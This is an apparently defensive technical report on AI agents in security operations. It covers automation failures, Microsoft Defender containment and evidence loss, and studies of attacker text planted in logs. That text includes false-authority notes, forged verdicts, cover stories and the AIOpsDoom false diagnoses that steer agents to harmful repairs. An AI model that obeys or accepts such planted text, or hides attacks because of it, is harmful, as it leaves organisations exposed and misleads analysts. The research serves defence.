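The total also has to cover every system that can remove something, because four controllers that each keep to a limit of ten nodes can together remove 40.

### Switching the automation off

Disabling failover at 9:36 AM was a repair that also tested whether failover was causing the connection errors by removing healthy capacity. The errors stopped once that capacity returned, whereas putting back nodes that were really broken should have made matters worse. The errors probably did not stop just because the original problem had passed, since the network backlog did not clear until 10:36 AM. However, it is unclear exactly when they stopped, because AWS's summary also extends the period of connection errors to 2:09 PM, when failover was turned back on.

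This kind of test is better at showing that automation caused a problem than at ruling it out. Stopping the Enactors just after midnight would not have restored any addresses, because the deletion had already happened. An engineer who saw no improvement might have wrongly ruled out the Enactors as the cause. A SOC that pauses an agent and sees no change should still review the agent's earlier actions.

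AWS did switch off its DNS automation, but for a different reason. By 5:38 AM it had disabled the Planner and Enactors in every region because engineers knew there was a race condition but not exactly what it was, and it could have occurred elsewhere. The existing records stayed in place and continued to work. AWS couldn't adjust capacity automatically in the meantime, but according to Kazuya's transcript, it adds DynamoDB capacity well before that capacity is needed. Engineers had a validated fix by 22 October and the automation running again in all regions by 28 October.

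Suppose laptops across a company keep losing their network connection, and the SOC has an agent that can isolate them. The SOC could pause the agent and lift its isolations in one office, while leaving it running in the others. If only that office recovers, the agent is probably the cause. Pausing it everywhere would end the harm sooner, but it would leave no office for comparison and weaken the defence against a real intruder. The test also requires actions that the SOC can undo, such as isolating a laptop. Wiping a laptop can't be undone, and it destroys the evidence of any attack.

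The off switch has to work without the system it stops, unlike the repair tools that needed a working Enactor. Surfing Complexity stresses that people also have to know when to use it. Even AWS took two hours and 44 minutes to disable failover after detecting the health check failures.

### Stale checks, other actors and repeated actions in AI agents

The Enactor rarely had a long gap between checking and acting, but an AI agent routinely has a gap because the model has to process what it has read before it acts. *Mind the Gap* (2025) defines the resulting weakness as an agent checking something in one step and using the result in a later one, assuming nothing has changed in between. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) examines this weakness in browser agents, where the page can change while the model is choosing its next click, and proposes checking again immediately before each action. This shortens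 the gap, but closing it requires an operation that checks and acts in a single step.

In the Singapore login example, an agent might see an open session from Singapore and decide to disable the account. Before it does, an analyst phones the employee, learns that she uses a foreign relay, and marks the session as legitimate. The agent then locks her out based on what it read earlier. The tool that disables accounts could prevent this by refusing to act if the account record had changed since the agent read it. But it would then also refuse if the personnel department had just updated the employee's phone number.

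*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) recommends testing, at the moment of the write, whether the facts that justify the action still hold. Here, the tool would check whether the session is still open and whether anyone has cleared it. For the Enactor, a version check would have been enough, since a newer plan should always take precedence over an older one.

An agent can also check a result too early. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026) calls an observation premature if it captures a temporary state before the system is ready, much as AWS's checker did with new servers. An agent that isolates a laptop and immediately tests the connection may find the connection still open, conclude that the isolation failed, and take a harsher step. A postcondition therefore needs to specify when it must start to hold.

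Timeouts cause a related problem. Zheng and colleagues note that a command can succeed even though the confirmation never arrives. If an agent resets a password, gets no confirmation and resets it again, the second reset invalidates the password the employee has just received. Engineers try to make commands idempotent, so that running them twice has the same effect as running them once. AWS's plans were idempotent, but this did not help because the harm came from applying an old plan after a new one.

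Two agents in a SOC could reproduce the AWS race almost exactly. One agent, delayed by a long investigation, installs an old set of detection rules over the current set. Another agent, which deletes old rule sets, then removes it. The SIEM now has no rules and raises no alerts, which analysts could mistake for a lack of suspicious activity.

The way AWS verified its fix is harder to apply to AI agents. Engineers built a mathematical model of the Enactors' possible states, searched it for sequences that led to failure, and compared it with the code. They found that the original design was sound and that later changes had introduced the race condition. Nobody can list all of an AI agent's possible decisions, but engineers can still model the tools through which it acts.

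The engineers also used Amazon Q, AWS's AI assistant, to search the logs afterwards. It placed the first anomaly at 6:49:33 UTC, but the deletion had happened at 6:48, so it had found an effect of the fault. This still helped them narrow the search. An agent with permission to repair whatever it found first would have worked on that effect instead of the cause.

A SOC would also need to adapt the limits on removals. AWS's nodes are largely interchangeable, but in a SOC, a limit that only counts actions would treat disabling a clerk's account the same as disabling a payment system's. Attacks, unlike faults, can also spread while the agent waits. If malicious software has infected 35 laptops and the agent may isolate only ten, the other 25 can infect more. An agent that reaches its limit should therefore call a person at once and provide a list of the remaining laptops with the evidence for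 each.

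## Automatic containment in Microsoft Defender: what a response does to the evidence

Isolating a laptop protects the rest of the network but changes what an investigator can later learn about the attack. Automatic attack disruption, a feature of Microsoft Defender, a family of security products that includes EDR, contains devices and accounts without waiting for an analyst. It combines machine-learning detectors, some of them small language models, with a fixed set of responses. This makes it closer to conventional automation than to an AI agent, but an agent that called the same responses would change the evidence in the same ways.

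### From signals to containment

According to Microsoft, Defender first combines signals from computers, accounts, email and cloud applications into a single incident. It then works out which devices and accounts the attacker controls, and contains them. It does not act on a single suspicious file or address. The feature is meant for attacks in progress, such as ransomware, which encrypts an organisation's files so that the attacker can demand payment. The main responses are:

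- **Isolate device** (in preview) blocks most of a computer's network traffic for a limited time but keeps its connection to Defender's cloud service.
- **Contain device** makes the other computers that run Defender refuse traffic to and from a suspicious machine. This also works on machines that don't run Defender themselves.
- **Disable user** suspends an account in the organisation's directory, the system that stores its accounts.
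- **Contain user** leaves the account enabled, but computers that run Defender refuse its remote logins and end its open remote sessions, along with every program running in them. It lapses within five days.

For critical machines such as domain controllers, which check logins across a Windows network, Defender blocks only certain ports and traffic directions so that the business can keep working.

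Customers choose a level of automation for each group of devices. Microsoft's *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities* lists full automation as the default for organisations that joined since August 2020. According to Microsoft's setup instructions, attack disruption runs without approval even at the "semi" level, which a cautious manager might choose expecting an analyst to approve each response. Only the "no automated response" level excludes a group of devices from attack disruption, and Microsoft advises against using that level for more than a few devices.

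### What Defender records and how an analyst reverses it

Defender tags the incident and shows a banner on the incident's page. A separate page, the Action center, lists past actions but doesn't show whether they are still in force. Microsoft has added a preview feature that marks each action as active or inactive, or shows "no status" if Defender can't determine which.

Current status matters because containment may never take effect, or may end without an analyst ending it. Containment of a user lasts at most five days, and Microsoft warns that a customer's own software may undo a response sooner. For example, a script that regularly checks that every current employee has a working account could re-enable one that Defender has just disabled. Microsoft's *Take response actions on a device* describes two other cases. If a laptop is offline when someone orders its isolation, Defender keeps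 trying for three days and then stops. A Linux computer leaves isolation when an administrator changes its firewall rules.

Defender's general table of device events records the traffic and logins that a containment blocked, but not the containment itself. If the intruder never tries the contained account again, that table has no trace of the response, and an AI agent that searched only there could wrongly report that Defender had done nothing. A newer table, DisruptionAndResponseEvents, lists the automatic actions across the organisation.

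By default, Defender uses the domain controller's own system account to disable accounts in Active Directory, Microsoft's directory for company networks. The directory's log therefore shows a domain controller as the actor, whether attack disruption or an analyst using Defender made the decision. An investigator also needs Defender's record to tell which it was.

An analyst can release a device or re-enable an account from the incident page. Microsoft advises finishing the investigation first, since an early release could let the attacker resume. Undoing "contain user" requires the Global Administrator role, which Microsoft says to reserve for emergencies, so an analyst on a night shift may be unable to correct a mistake. Computers that reach the internet through a web proxy may also fail to recover from isolation. Undoing a response restores access but doesn't bring back the programs Defender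 closed or the contents of their memory.

### What the 99% figure measures

Microsoft claims a confidence level of 99% or higher for containment actions, based on data from real customers. This is precision, the share of detections that are correct. If 99% held for a single customer with 200 detections a year, about two would be false alarms. Precision does not count missed attacks, so a detector could reach 99% by acting only on the most obvious ones.

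Microsoft also decides which detections were correct, using machine-learning output, correlation across its products and expert judgement. Some of the signals that led to a detection may therefore also count as evidence that it was correct. Containment makes detections harder to check, because when Defender isolates a laptop and nothing more happens, it may have stopped an attack or there may never have been one.

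Before releasing a detector widely, Microsoft tests it in audit mode, which normally means that the detector logs what it would have done but takes no action. This is a better test than letting the detector act, because investigators can see what happens next. A figure from an outside team that had checked a random sample of detections and looked for missed attacks would be stronger evidence than Microsoft's own figure.

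### What each response removes

*Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving* (Brezinski and Killalea, 2002) recommends collecting evidence in order of volatility, starting with what disappears fastest. The processor's registers and cache come first, followed by memory, the list of running processes and the tables of network connections. Temporary files come next, then the disk, then logs held on other machines, and then backups and other archives. Each response removes evidence from a different part of this list.

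| Response | What the SOC loses | What it can still examine |
|---|---|---|
| End a process | The process's memory and open connections | Files on disk, earlier logs |
| Reimage a computer (erase it and reinstall) | Memory, files and local logs | Logs and copies stored elsewhere |
| Isolate a computer | Further traffic between the intruder and the computer | Memory, disk, the computer's own telemetry |
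| Disable an account | Further activity under that account | Earlier logs, failed logins |

Ending a process can destroy evidence an investigation needs, because some malware exists only in memory. That memory may also hold the key the malware used to encrypt files. "Contain user" carries this risk because it closes every program in the intruder's remote sessions.

Isolation usually leaves memory and disk intact, but it can stop the SOC from monitoring the computer. A laptop that sends all its traffic through a VPN, an encrypted connection to the company network, can't reach Defender's cloud service once Defender isolates it. Isolating a server that hosts virtual machines cuts off all of them. Brezinski and Killalea also warn of malware that checks whether it is still online and wipes the evidence if it isn't.

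Disabling an account may push the intruder on to another. In the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Technical Approaches to Uncovering and Remediating Malicious Activity* (2020), agencies from five countries list early password resets among the common mistakes, because an intruder who holds several sets of credentials will switch to one the SOC isn't watching. They make a similar argument about blocking the intruder's servers, which are cheap to replace.

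A response can also produce new evidence. After Defender applies "contain user", each blocked attempt raises an alert that includes the name of the computer the intruder tried to reach. In the Singapore case, those alerts could show what the intruder was looking for.

### Whether to collect or contain first

Official guidance differs on whether to collect evidence before containing an attack. The five agencies recommend collecting evidence first, then containing the attack in ways that don't alert the intruder. Brezinski and Killalea place "remove external avenues for change" before collection, which would allow a SOC to isolate a laptop and then copy its memory. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), from the US standards agency, leaves the choice to the organisation. It suggests considering automatic containment for some cases while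 also letting staff choose actions manually, and warns that an intruder may reach other systems while the organisation deliberately delays containment.

Copying an infected laptop's memory before isolating it gives malware time to spread. Copying 16 gigabytes over a 100-megabit-per-second connection takes about 21 minutes. If the number of infected laptops doubles every five minutes, one becomes about 19 in that time. Isolating the first laptop immediately and copying its memory afterwards avoids most of that spread, but risks triggering malware that wipes itself.

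Isolation should therefore usually come first for fast-spreading malware. When an intruder has been quietly in the network for months, isolating one laptop may reveal the investigation and still leave the intruder several other ways in. The five agencies' order makes more sense in that case, provided someone is watching the intruder closely enough to step in. An automatic system has to judge which kind of attack it faces, often from the first few minutes of evidence.

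Neither kind of attack is a reason to reimage a computer before copying its contents. If the computer is already isolated, the main drawback of waiting is that its owner can't use it, and a replacement laptop solves that.

### What to save before acting

Copying the full memory before every action would be slow and expensive, but much of the useful evidence is small. A list of running processes and open connections takes seconds to save, so an agent could save one before every isolation and make full memory copies only when it is about to end a process or erase a machine.

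Defender can collect an "investigation package" from a Windows computer. Microsoft's list of its contents includes running processes, network connections, scheduled tasks and the security log, but no copy of memory. Collection can fail if the battery is low or the connection is metered, and a summary file in the package lists any errors. An agent should read that summary before continuing, because it could otherwise mistake missing data for a sign that the computer is clean.

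The package also depends on software running on the suspect machine. Brezinski and Killalea advise against trusting its programs and recommend bringing tools on read-only media. That is impractical for thousands of laptops, but a SOC can compare the package with network logs recorded elsewhere. A connection that appears in those logs but not in the laptop's list is worth investigating.

The agent should also write down what it is about to do. For the Singapore login, the record would contain:

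- the account's current settings, including its recovery phone numbers, and its open sessions
- the log entries that led the agent to act, copied in full
- the exact command, the reason for it and the expected result
- the time in UTC, and which agent or person gave the order.

Writing this record before the action matters because an agent that crashes halfway, or cuts off its own connection, may never write a report afterwards. The record also needs to be stored where the agent can't alter it. NIST similarly recommends ensuring that records of what responders did remain unaltered and that their origin is known.

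Saving more evidence reduces privacy. A memory copy from an employee's laptop may contain private messages and passwords, so access to it needs tight limits.

### Baselines that include the agent's own work

Other effects of automated response build up over weeks. Many detection tools build a baseline of normal activity and flag departures from it. The five agencies recommend this method, in which responders calculate normal traffic patterns from large amounts of data. An agent that investigates and repairs computers all day adds its own activity to those data.

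Suppose people make an average of 20 remote administrator logins a day on a group of servers, with a standard deviation (a measure of the usual variation) of 5. An alarm set three standard deviations above the average goes off at more than 35 logins. An intruder who adds 30 logins to an average day brings the total to 50 and triggers it.

Now an agent starts making about 100 logins a day, with a standard deviation of 10. At first these logins set off the alarm. Once the tool has learned the new pattern, the average is 120, the combined standard deviation is about 11, and the threshold is about 154. The same intruder brings the total to 150, which is too low to set off the alarm.

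Keeping a separate baseline for people would restore the old threshold of 35. It wouldn't help much if the intruder had stolen the agent's own account, since 30 extra logins would only bring that account to its threshold of 130. A better check is to compare the account's logins with the records the agent writes before acting. Each login should match a record, so the intruder's 30 logins would stand out even if the total looked normal.

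When Defender contains a user on a domain controller, it changes Group Policy, the settings that Windows computers in an organisation share. Microsoft warns that customers who monitor those settings may receive an alert, and that undoing the containment causes a second change. Intruders also use Group Policy to spread malware, so permanently silencing these alerts could hide an attack. A SOC could instead close an alert only if the change matches a recorded containment in time and content.

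### When alerts fall from 40 to 8

A drop in alerts after a SOC introduces an agent looks like success. Whether it is depends on how the number comes about:

alerts = incidents × detection rate × (1 − share fixed before alerting)

The detection rate is the share of incidents that the tools detect. The last term accounts for incidents that the tools detect but an agent repairs before any alert reaches the SOC. In this made-up example, daily alerts fall from 40 to 8, which could happen in at least four ways.

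| Situation | Incidents a day | Detection rate | Fixed before alerting | Alerts | Records of silent fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the agent | 50 | 80% | 0% | 40 | 0 |
| 80% fewer incidents | 10 | 80% | 0% | 8 | 0 |
| Same incidents, 80% fixed silently | 50 | 80% | 80% | 8 | 32 |
| Twice the incidents, 90% fixed silently | 100 | 80% | 90% | 8 | 72 |
| Sensors failing | 50 | 16% | 0% | 8 | 0 |

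The alert count alone can't separate these cases. If the agent writes a record before each silent fix, the SOC can add those records to the alerts. A total of 8 then fits a real fall in incidents, 40 means that only who handles the incidents has changed, and 80 means that attacks have doubled while the alert chart shows an improvement.

The SOC still can't tell from the records whether incidents have fallen or sensors are failing, since both give a total of 8. It can find out by planting canary events, which are harmless test events. If it plants 20, about 16 should produce an alert or a record at a detection rate of 80%, but only about three at 16%. The SOC also has to count incidents rather than actions, because an agent that ends a process, deletes a file and resets a password in one incident would otherwise add three to the total.

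Defender's attack disruption tags incidents and leaves them in view, but other Defender settings reduce the number of open alerts. One closes an alert automatically if Defender finds no threat or has removed the one it found. A US Defense Department configuration guide requires administrators to turn this setting on, according to STIG Viewer's *Microsoft Defender for Endpoint (MDE) must enable Automatically Resolve Alerts* (2025). Microsoft notes that the setting can affect a device's risk level, which Defender calculates from active alerts. A laptop that Defender cleans five times in a week could therefore look as safe as one that was never infected, even though the cause of the infections is probably still there.

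Even a software update can lower the count. In February 2026, Microsoft switched on six built-in rules that automatically close or reclassify some minor alerts. A SOC that compared its January and March queues could have seen fewer alerts even if attacks had not changed. Counting every alert Defender created, including those it closed or reclassified, would avoid much of this error.

### Verdicts that become training data

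A SOC's closed tickets are a natural source of training data, since each one pairs evidence with a verdict. If an agent gave the verdicts, the next model trained on those tickets may learn the agent's mistakes, which makes training another closed loop.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 alerts are real attacks, and the agent recognises six but closes the other four as harmless. The SOC trains a new model on these verdicts and tests it on more alerts that the agent labelled with the same proportion of mistakes. A model that repeats the agent's errors gets a perfect score. A better model that flags all ten attacks appears to raise four false alarms, so its measured precision is 60%, although its true precision is 100%. The SOC would probably choose the worse model.

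Mistaken containments can also enter the training data as successes. If an agent isolates a harmless laptop and the suspicious activity stops, the ticket may be labelled "attack contained", and the next model learns to isolate similar laptops.

Microsoft trains its attack disruption models partly on past incidents and on lessons from reviewing them. Microsoft also has experts review the system's decisions, which should catch some wrong labels. Any company that trains on closed tickets has to guard against a model learning from its own unchecked verdicts, but Microsoft's use of past incidents isn't evidence that Defender does this.

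A SOC can record with each label whether a person or a program assigned it, and can test new models on alerts that people have judged without seeing the agent's verdict. Those alerts must include some that the agent closed, because the attacks it missed are among the closed alerts. For alerts that led to containment, the reviewers also need the evidence that the agent saved before it acted, because the computer may no longer have it.

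## Attacker text in the logs: an experiment on AI alert analysis

Unaltered logs can still mislead an AI agent, because attackers write part of them. When a program contacts a company's web server, the server logs the web address the program requested and the browser name it gave. When someone tries to log in, the log includes the username they typed, even if no such account exists. An attacker can choose all of these values, and the log is still accurate when it records them. Storing the log where nobody can change it also preserves the attacker's text.

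### How a log entry can act as an instruction

In the Singapore login, the identity service supplied the time and the network address, but any browser name in the entry came from the intruder's computer, which could send a whole sentence in that field. A SIEM rule that compares cities would ignore the sentence, but a language model would read it. The model receives the SOC's instructions and the log entries as one sequence of text, and nothing in that format forces it to treat the entries only as evidence. Developers train models to tell instructions from evidence, which makes mistakes rarer but doesn't rule them out.

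*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines prompt injection as untrusted content that enters a model's prompt (the text it works from) and overrides or subverts the intended instructions. The injection is indirect if the attacker leaves the text in data that the model reads later, such as a log.

Logs are an unusually easy route for this. An attacker who hides text in a web page has to wait for a model to open the page, whereas a SOC collects records of hostile traffic on purpose. One request can carry both the attack and the text meant to hide it. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (Manivannan and Alharthi, 2026) adds that decoys, fake resources set up to attract intruders, make the problem worse. An intruder who suspects that a storage folder is a decoy can save files there under names written for the agent that will investigate.

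### The Watchtower experiment

Pandey and Bhujang (*Poisoning the Watchtower*, 2026) measured how often attacker text in logs misleads a model that assists analysts. They assume the attacker is an outsider who has no password but can send traffic to the company's public services. The attacker knows that a language model reads the logs at some point, but doesn't know its instructions. The model can't run commands or change any system, so the harm comes from the wrong advice it gives an analyst.

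The researchers generated 200 log entries for each condition. Of these, 120 recorded attacks, such as database commands sent through a web form or bulk login attempts with stolen passwords. They added text to one attacker-writable field of every malicious entry, using one of four kinds:

- a direct command to disregard earlier instructions
- a false claim of authority, which poses as a note from someone in the SOC
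- forged structure, which imitates the end of the log data followed by a finished verdict
- text made to look encoded, to confuse keyword filters.

OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, then classified the entries, summarised them or recommended a response. Pandey and Bhujang tested each of the four kinds of text on each task, with no defence and with three simple ones, for a total of 48 conditions. "Labelled fields" puts tags around each field and warns the model that the contents are untrusted data. "Keyword filter" adds a program that first removes suspicious phrases. "Fixed answers" uses the labels without the filter and restricts the output to a set form, such as one of a few verdicts or prewritten sentences.

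An attack on classification succeeded if the model labelled the malicious entry benign, and an attack on recommendations succeeded if the model advised doing nothing or not escalating. An attack on summaries succeeded if the summary accepted the planted text, left out the attack or wrongly concluded that the entry was harmless. Averaged over all tasks and kinds of planted text, attacks succeeded 26.6% of the time with no defence, 17.3% with labelled fields, 13.2% with the keyword filter and 11.8% with fixed answers.

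These averages understate the risk because they include two kinds of text that rarely or never worked. Encoded-looking text failed in every condition, and direct commands never changed a classification. A sensible attacker would use one of the other two kinds.

| Task | Planted text | No defence | Labelled fields | Keyword filter | Fixed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | False authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
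| Classification | Forged structure | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summary | False authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summary | Forged structure | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Recommendation | False authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Recommendation | Forged structure | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

The six rows average 50.5% with no defence and 23.5% with fixed answers. The keyword filter does about as well, at 22.5%. Fixed answers are the strongest defence overall only because they also stopped nearly all of the direct commands, which were the weaker attack.

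Fixed answers did worse than labelled fields alone against false authority in classification, at 33% compared with 15%. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that the model has already taken in the false claim by the time the software restricts its answer, and that having fewer possible answers pushes more of the doubtful cases towards "benign". Their experiment doesn't test this explanation. Each main figure has a margin of error of 7 to 9 percentage points, so many of the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

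The paper reports no results for the same malicious entries without planted text, which would show how many attacks the model missed by itself. The 120 entries with direct commands are a rough substitute. The model labelled none of them benign, so it could evidently recognise the attacks, but a command to disregard instructions is itself suspicious and may have helped it detect some of them. The paper also reports no false-alarm rates for the 80 benign entries, so a defence that worked by labelling more harmless traffic malicious would look better than it was.

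### Why summaries were easiest to manipulate

Summarising logs involves more choices than classifying them, which takes one decision per entry. These choices include which details matter, what to leave out and how to describe a doubtful event, and planted text can affect any of them.

With no defence, forged structure succeeded in 96% of summaries, but none was scored as containing an explicit "benign" verdict. The summaries left out the attack, softened it or implied that nobody needed to act. A SOC that searched its summaries for unjustified "benign" verdicts would have missed nearly all of these successes. The counts may be less reliable than they look, because the paper's example from this task is a summary that calls a database attack benign.

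An omission is also harder for a reader to notice than a false statement. An analyst can check the morning report's claim that the Singapore login was harmless, but nothing prompts her to look up a login that the report doesn't mention. A program could catch omissions by comparing each report with the SIEM's list of alerts and rejecting any report that leaves out a serious one. The program would still accept a report that mentioned the alert but played it down, so analysts need the original alert beside the summary.

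### What later tests found

Results from gpt-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, are weak evidence about the agents that SOCs buy in late 2026. The model is poor at triage even without planted text. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), it judged 75% of 100 alerts correctly, while GPT-5 reached 98% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 96%. Models also differ widely in how readily they follow text in logs. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) gave eight models tools for running commands, and they ran a planted command in 0% to 86.2% of trials, depending on the model.

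Findings of this kind go out of date quickly. To measure this, Pandey and Bhujang built a simple simulation of an AI analyst from earlier research into prompt injection and compared it with gpt-4o-mini. The simulation predicted that direct commands would fool an undefended classifier 92% of the time, but the actual rate with gpt-4o-mini was zero. A SOC should therefore test the model it uses, and repeat the test whenever the model or its instructions change.

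A later study found a higher attack success rate than Watchtower's 26.6%. In *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested three production models on 12,847 log entries, 2,569 of which contained planted text. Attacks succeeded 83.4% of the time on average, but the two rates aren't directly comparable because the goals here included leaking information and creating false alarms as well as hiding activity. Splitting the planted text across several entries, which gets past a filter that checks entries one at a time, succeeded 76.4% of the time. Combining input filters, stronger instructions and output checks reduced successful attacks by 90.4%, but 8.4% still got through.

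The newest test suggests that planted instructions affect current models less than planted innocent explanations do. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated a large company's logs and had Google's Gemini 3.1 flash-lite and Gemini 4 triage the alerts. Fixed instruction-like text caused flash-lite to close one attack and Gemini 4 to close none. Canale then had another model act as the attacker, writing text and trying again after receiving each verdict. Among the attacks that flash-lite hadn't closed without planted text, this attacker got 22% closed on the first attempt and 56% within eight. Against Gemini 4, it got 17% closed on the first attempt, and three more attempts didn't raise that figure.

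The attacker text that worked falsely justified the activity, for example by describing it as approved maintenance or citing a ticket number. Warning a model to treat every field as data doesn't help here, because the model can follow that instruction and still draw the wrong conclusion from a lie, as a human analyst might.

Canale's attacker could see the verdicts on alerts, which real intruders usually can't because a SOC doesn't announce them. But intruders can sometimes infer a verdict. If an intruder's session is still open an hour later, the SOC has probably not acted on the alert. The test was a simulation by a single researcher, and results may differ on real logs.

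The models' ordinary errors were a larger problem than the planted text. In a separate run with no planted text, the two models closed every alert for 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks that the detectors had found. A SOC that tested only for prompt injection would miss these errors.

### Evidence from deployed products

There is less public evidence from products in use. Tenable, a security company, found the weakness in Google's Gemini Cloud Assist, which answers questions about a customer's cloud systems. According to Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability* (2025), an attacker could put text in the browser name of a web request. When a user later asked the assistant about the logs, that text could make the assistant's summary include a link to a fraudulent website. The product showed the full log entry only if the user clicked for more details,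 so the source of the link was easy to miss.

Tenable reported the problem in December 2024, and Google said in March 2025 that it had fixed it. The assistant no longer shows clickable links in log summaries. This removes one way to exploit the weakness, but attacker text doesn't need a link to make a summary leave out an attack.

Real systems may also block some planted text by accident. A SIEM can shorten, reformat or drop fields before a model reads the entry. *Poisoning the SOC*, a poster by Seymour at the 2026 DEF CON hacking conference, describes a test of which attacker-written fields pass through a production SIEM and influence the agents that use it. The abstract gives no figures. A SOC can easily test which fields get through by sending a harmless marked phrase in each field of a request to its own website and checking which phrases appear in the agent's prompt.

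### Showing where each field came from

Pandey and Bhujang recommend keeping attacker-written text separate from instructions and showing the origin of every field wherever analysts or models see it. For the Singapore login, this could look as follows.

| Part of the entry | Source of the value | Use in a "harmless" verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Identity service | Can support it |
| Network address | Identity service, from the connection | Can support it, but a relay hides the user's location |
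| Device | A certificate issued by the company | Can support it if the laptop itself is clean |
| Browser name | The visitor's software | Can't support it alone |
| Attempted username | The visitor | Can't support it alone |

Manivannan and Alharthi propose a similar division for cloud logs. Software would shorten and mark the values that visitors supply before a model reads them. It would never use the raw text of those values to group events. Their prototype groups events only by fields from the cloud provider, but it doesn't yet include the other protections.

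Pandey and Bhujang would also require the model to cite the fields behind every benign verdict. A program could then look up the origin of each cited field and send the alert to an analyst if the verdict was based only on the visitor's claims. This would also help against cover stories, because if the model cited a maintenance ticket mentioned in a command, the program could check whether the ticket exists in the company's system and covers that machine and time.

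Neither paper tested these checks. Like the university agent's screenshots, a citation can be genuine while the verdict is wrong. In Canale's experiments, every event the models cited was in the evidence, but they still closed many real attacks.

Text that addresses the model can also reveal an attack, because fields such as the browser name should hold only data. Zhang and colleagues recommend watching for instructions in these fields. They also suggest recording where outside text appears in the prompt, because models may give more weight to text near the end. Commercial filters aren't yet dependable at detecting planted instructions in logs. Shah found that Microsoft's filter caught one of 32 planted texts inside logs and Google's caught none, although both detected the same text without the log formatting. Even a perfect filter for instructions might miss a cover story, because it contains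 none.

### Limiting what the model may close

The remaining remedy is to give the model less authority. Pandey and Bhujang say its output on serious alerts should be advisory only, and that the model should not recommend inaction without explicit evidence that a program can check.

Canale tested a version of this. Fixed rules sent the highest-risk alerts straight to analysts, and the model could close others only if it stated a confidence of at least 90%. The detectors found 127 attacks in three simulations, and 102 of them reached analysts regardless of the model's output. Gemini 4 hid none of the other 25 from analysts, and false alarms fell from 17.8 to 5.8 a day.

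The retrying attacker tried to hide seven attacks in this setup and hid none. In two cases Gemini 4 closed the alert, but the same attack had raised another alert that the attacker's text couldn't reach. But in three new simulations without that attacker, the model hid four attacks. The fixed rules protect only what the detectors already rate as dangerous, so catching an attack that looks minor still depends on the model's judgement.

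## False telemetry that leads to a harmful repair: the AIOpsDoom experiments

Attacker text in a log can do more damage when the agent that reads it also repairs systems. In *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025) tested whether an outsider could lead such an agent to choose a repair that weakens the system it maintains. They posted the study in August 2025, and USENIX Security published a revised version in 2026. The agents they tested find and fix faults in IT systems, a field called AIOps (AI for IT operations), and do no security work. The researchers expect the attack to carry over easily to SOC agents, which use similar telemetry and tools, but didn't test any.

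### How an outsider supplies the diagnosis

The attacker has no privileged access and doesn't know which model the agent uses or what the system logs. The attack needs only a public website or similar interface, and a system that logs some of what visitors send. Most systems do this when a request fails, because engineers need to see what caused the failure. So the attacker sends requests that are bound to fail and plants text in them.

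The planted text gives a false explanation that matches the errors the attacker is causing, and proposes a fix that follows sensibly from the explanation but helps the attacker. A burst of failed requests can also set off the alert that starts the agent. The attacker then controls the symptom, the alert and the diagnosis, so all three agree.

The researchers' tool, AIOpsDoom, automates the process with one component that lists the places where a site accepts input and another that sends the failing requests. The tool sent 120 requests to a test social network, and they left the planted text in 29 telemetry records.

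In one run, a burst of "page not found" errors triggered the agent. It checked several metrics and then read the web server's log, where the attacker had planted a claim that the server software was too old for the site's encryption settings. The agent recommended installing an upgrade from a software source that the attacker had named. It also looked up the server's exact version number, which was not in the planted text, and included it in its report, which made the false diagnosis more convincing.

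### The right goal, pursued on false evidence

Unlike an injected command, AIOpsDoom's planted text doesn't change the agent's task. The agent still submits a cause and a fix, but it bases both on a record that an outsider wrote. The researchers call this "adversarial reward-hacking". Reward hacking is when an AI system meets its stated objective through a shortcut that its designers didn't want, and here the attacker supplies the shortcut.

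For comparison, the researchers replaced the false diagnoses with ten standard injected commands, delivered in the same way and in one of the easiest settings for the attacker. None of the commands worked. The agent recognised an attack in 54% of the runs and ignored the planted text in 43%. An agent can therefore be good at refusing commands in logs and still accept a false explanation, much like the models that closed alerts because of a cover story about maintenance.

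Shah found a similar pattern with planted commands. GPT-4o refused to run the command in all five trials when the entry was marked as a system override, but ran it in all five when the entry cited a made-up operating procedure.

### Results of 180 trials

The AIOpsDoom experiments used three applications from AIOpsLab, a benchmark for operations agents: a social network, an online shop and a hotel booking system. They tested two agents. ReAct alternates between reasoning and using tools, while Flash also supervises its own workflow and can draw on past failures. Each agent ran on GPT-4o and on GPT-4.1, and the attacker had three possible goals. Each of the 36 combinations of application, agent, model and goal was run five times, and the attack succeeded in 162 of the 180 trials (90%).

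| What varied | Setting | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Social network | 97% |
| | Online shop | 92% |
| | Hotel booking | 82% |
| Agent | ReAct | 91% |
| | Flash | 89% |
| Model | GPT-4o | 96% |
| | GPT-4.1 | 84% |
| Harmful repair | Return to a vulnerable software version | 93% |
| | Weaken a security setting | 88% |
| | Add the attacker's software source | 88% |

The hotel system was the hardest to attack because it recorded only the web addresses that visitors requested, and encoding those addresses garbled the attacker's text. In the online shop, the attack worked in 92% of trials even though 100 requests left only about five or six planted records on average. The most resistant combination, Flash with GPT-4.1, still chose the harmful repair in 82% of trials.

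A trial counted as a success if the agent's proposed repair matched the attacker's goal, whether or not anyone carried it out. Another model, o4-mini, judged the match. The researchers checked about 20 of its judgements by hand and found no mistakes, but that result is compatible with an error rate of up to about 14%. The published version also counts 13 failed hotel runs in one place, although the 82% success rate implies 11.

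A larger limitation is that the applications had no real fault. The only alternative to the attacker's explanation was that someone was sending bad requests. During a real outage, the telemetry would also contain evidence of the true cause, but the agent might still accept the attacker's explanation. *SREGym* (2026), a benchmark of agents that diagnose and repair live systems, found that unrelated noise reduced diagnosis success for every combination of agent and model. In several cases, the agent found evidence of the real cause but disregarded it because it was pursuing the noise.

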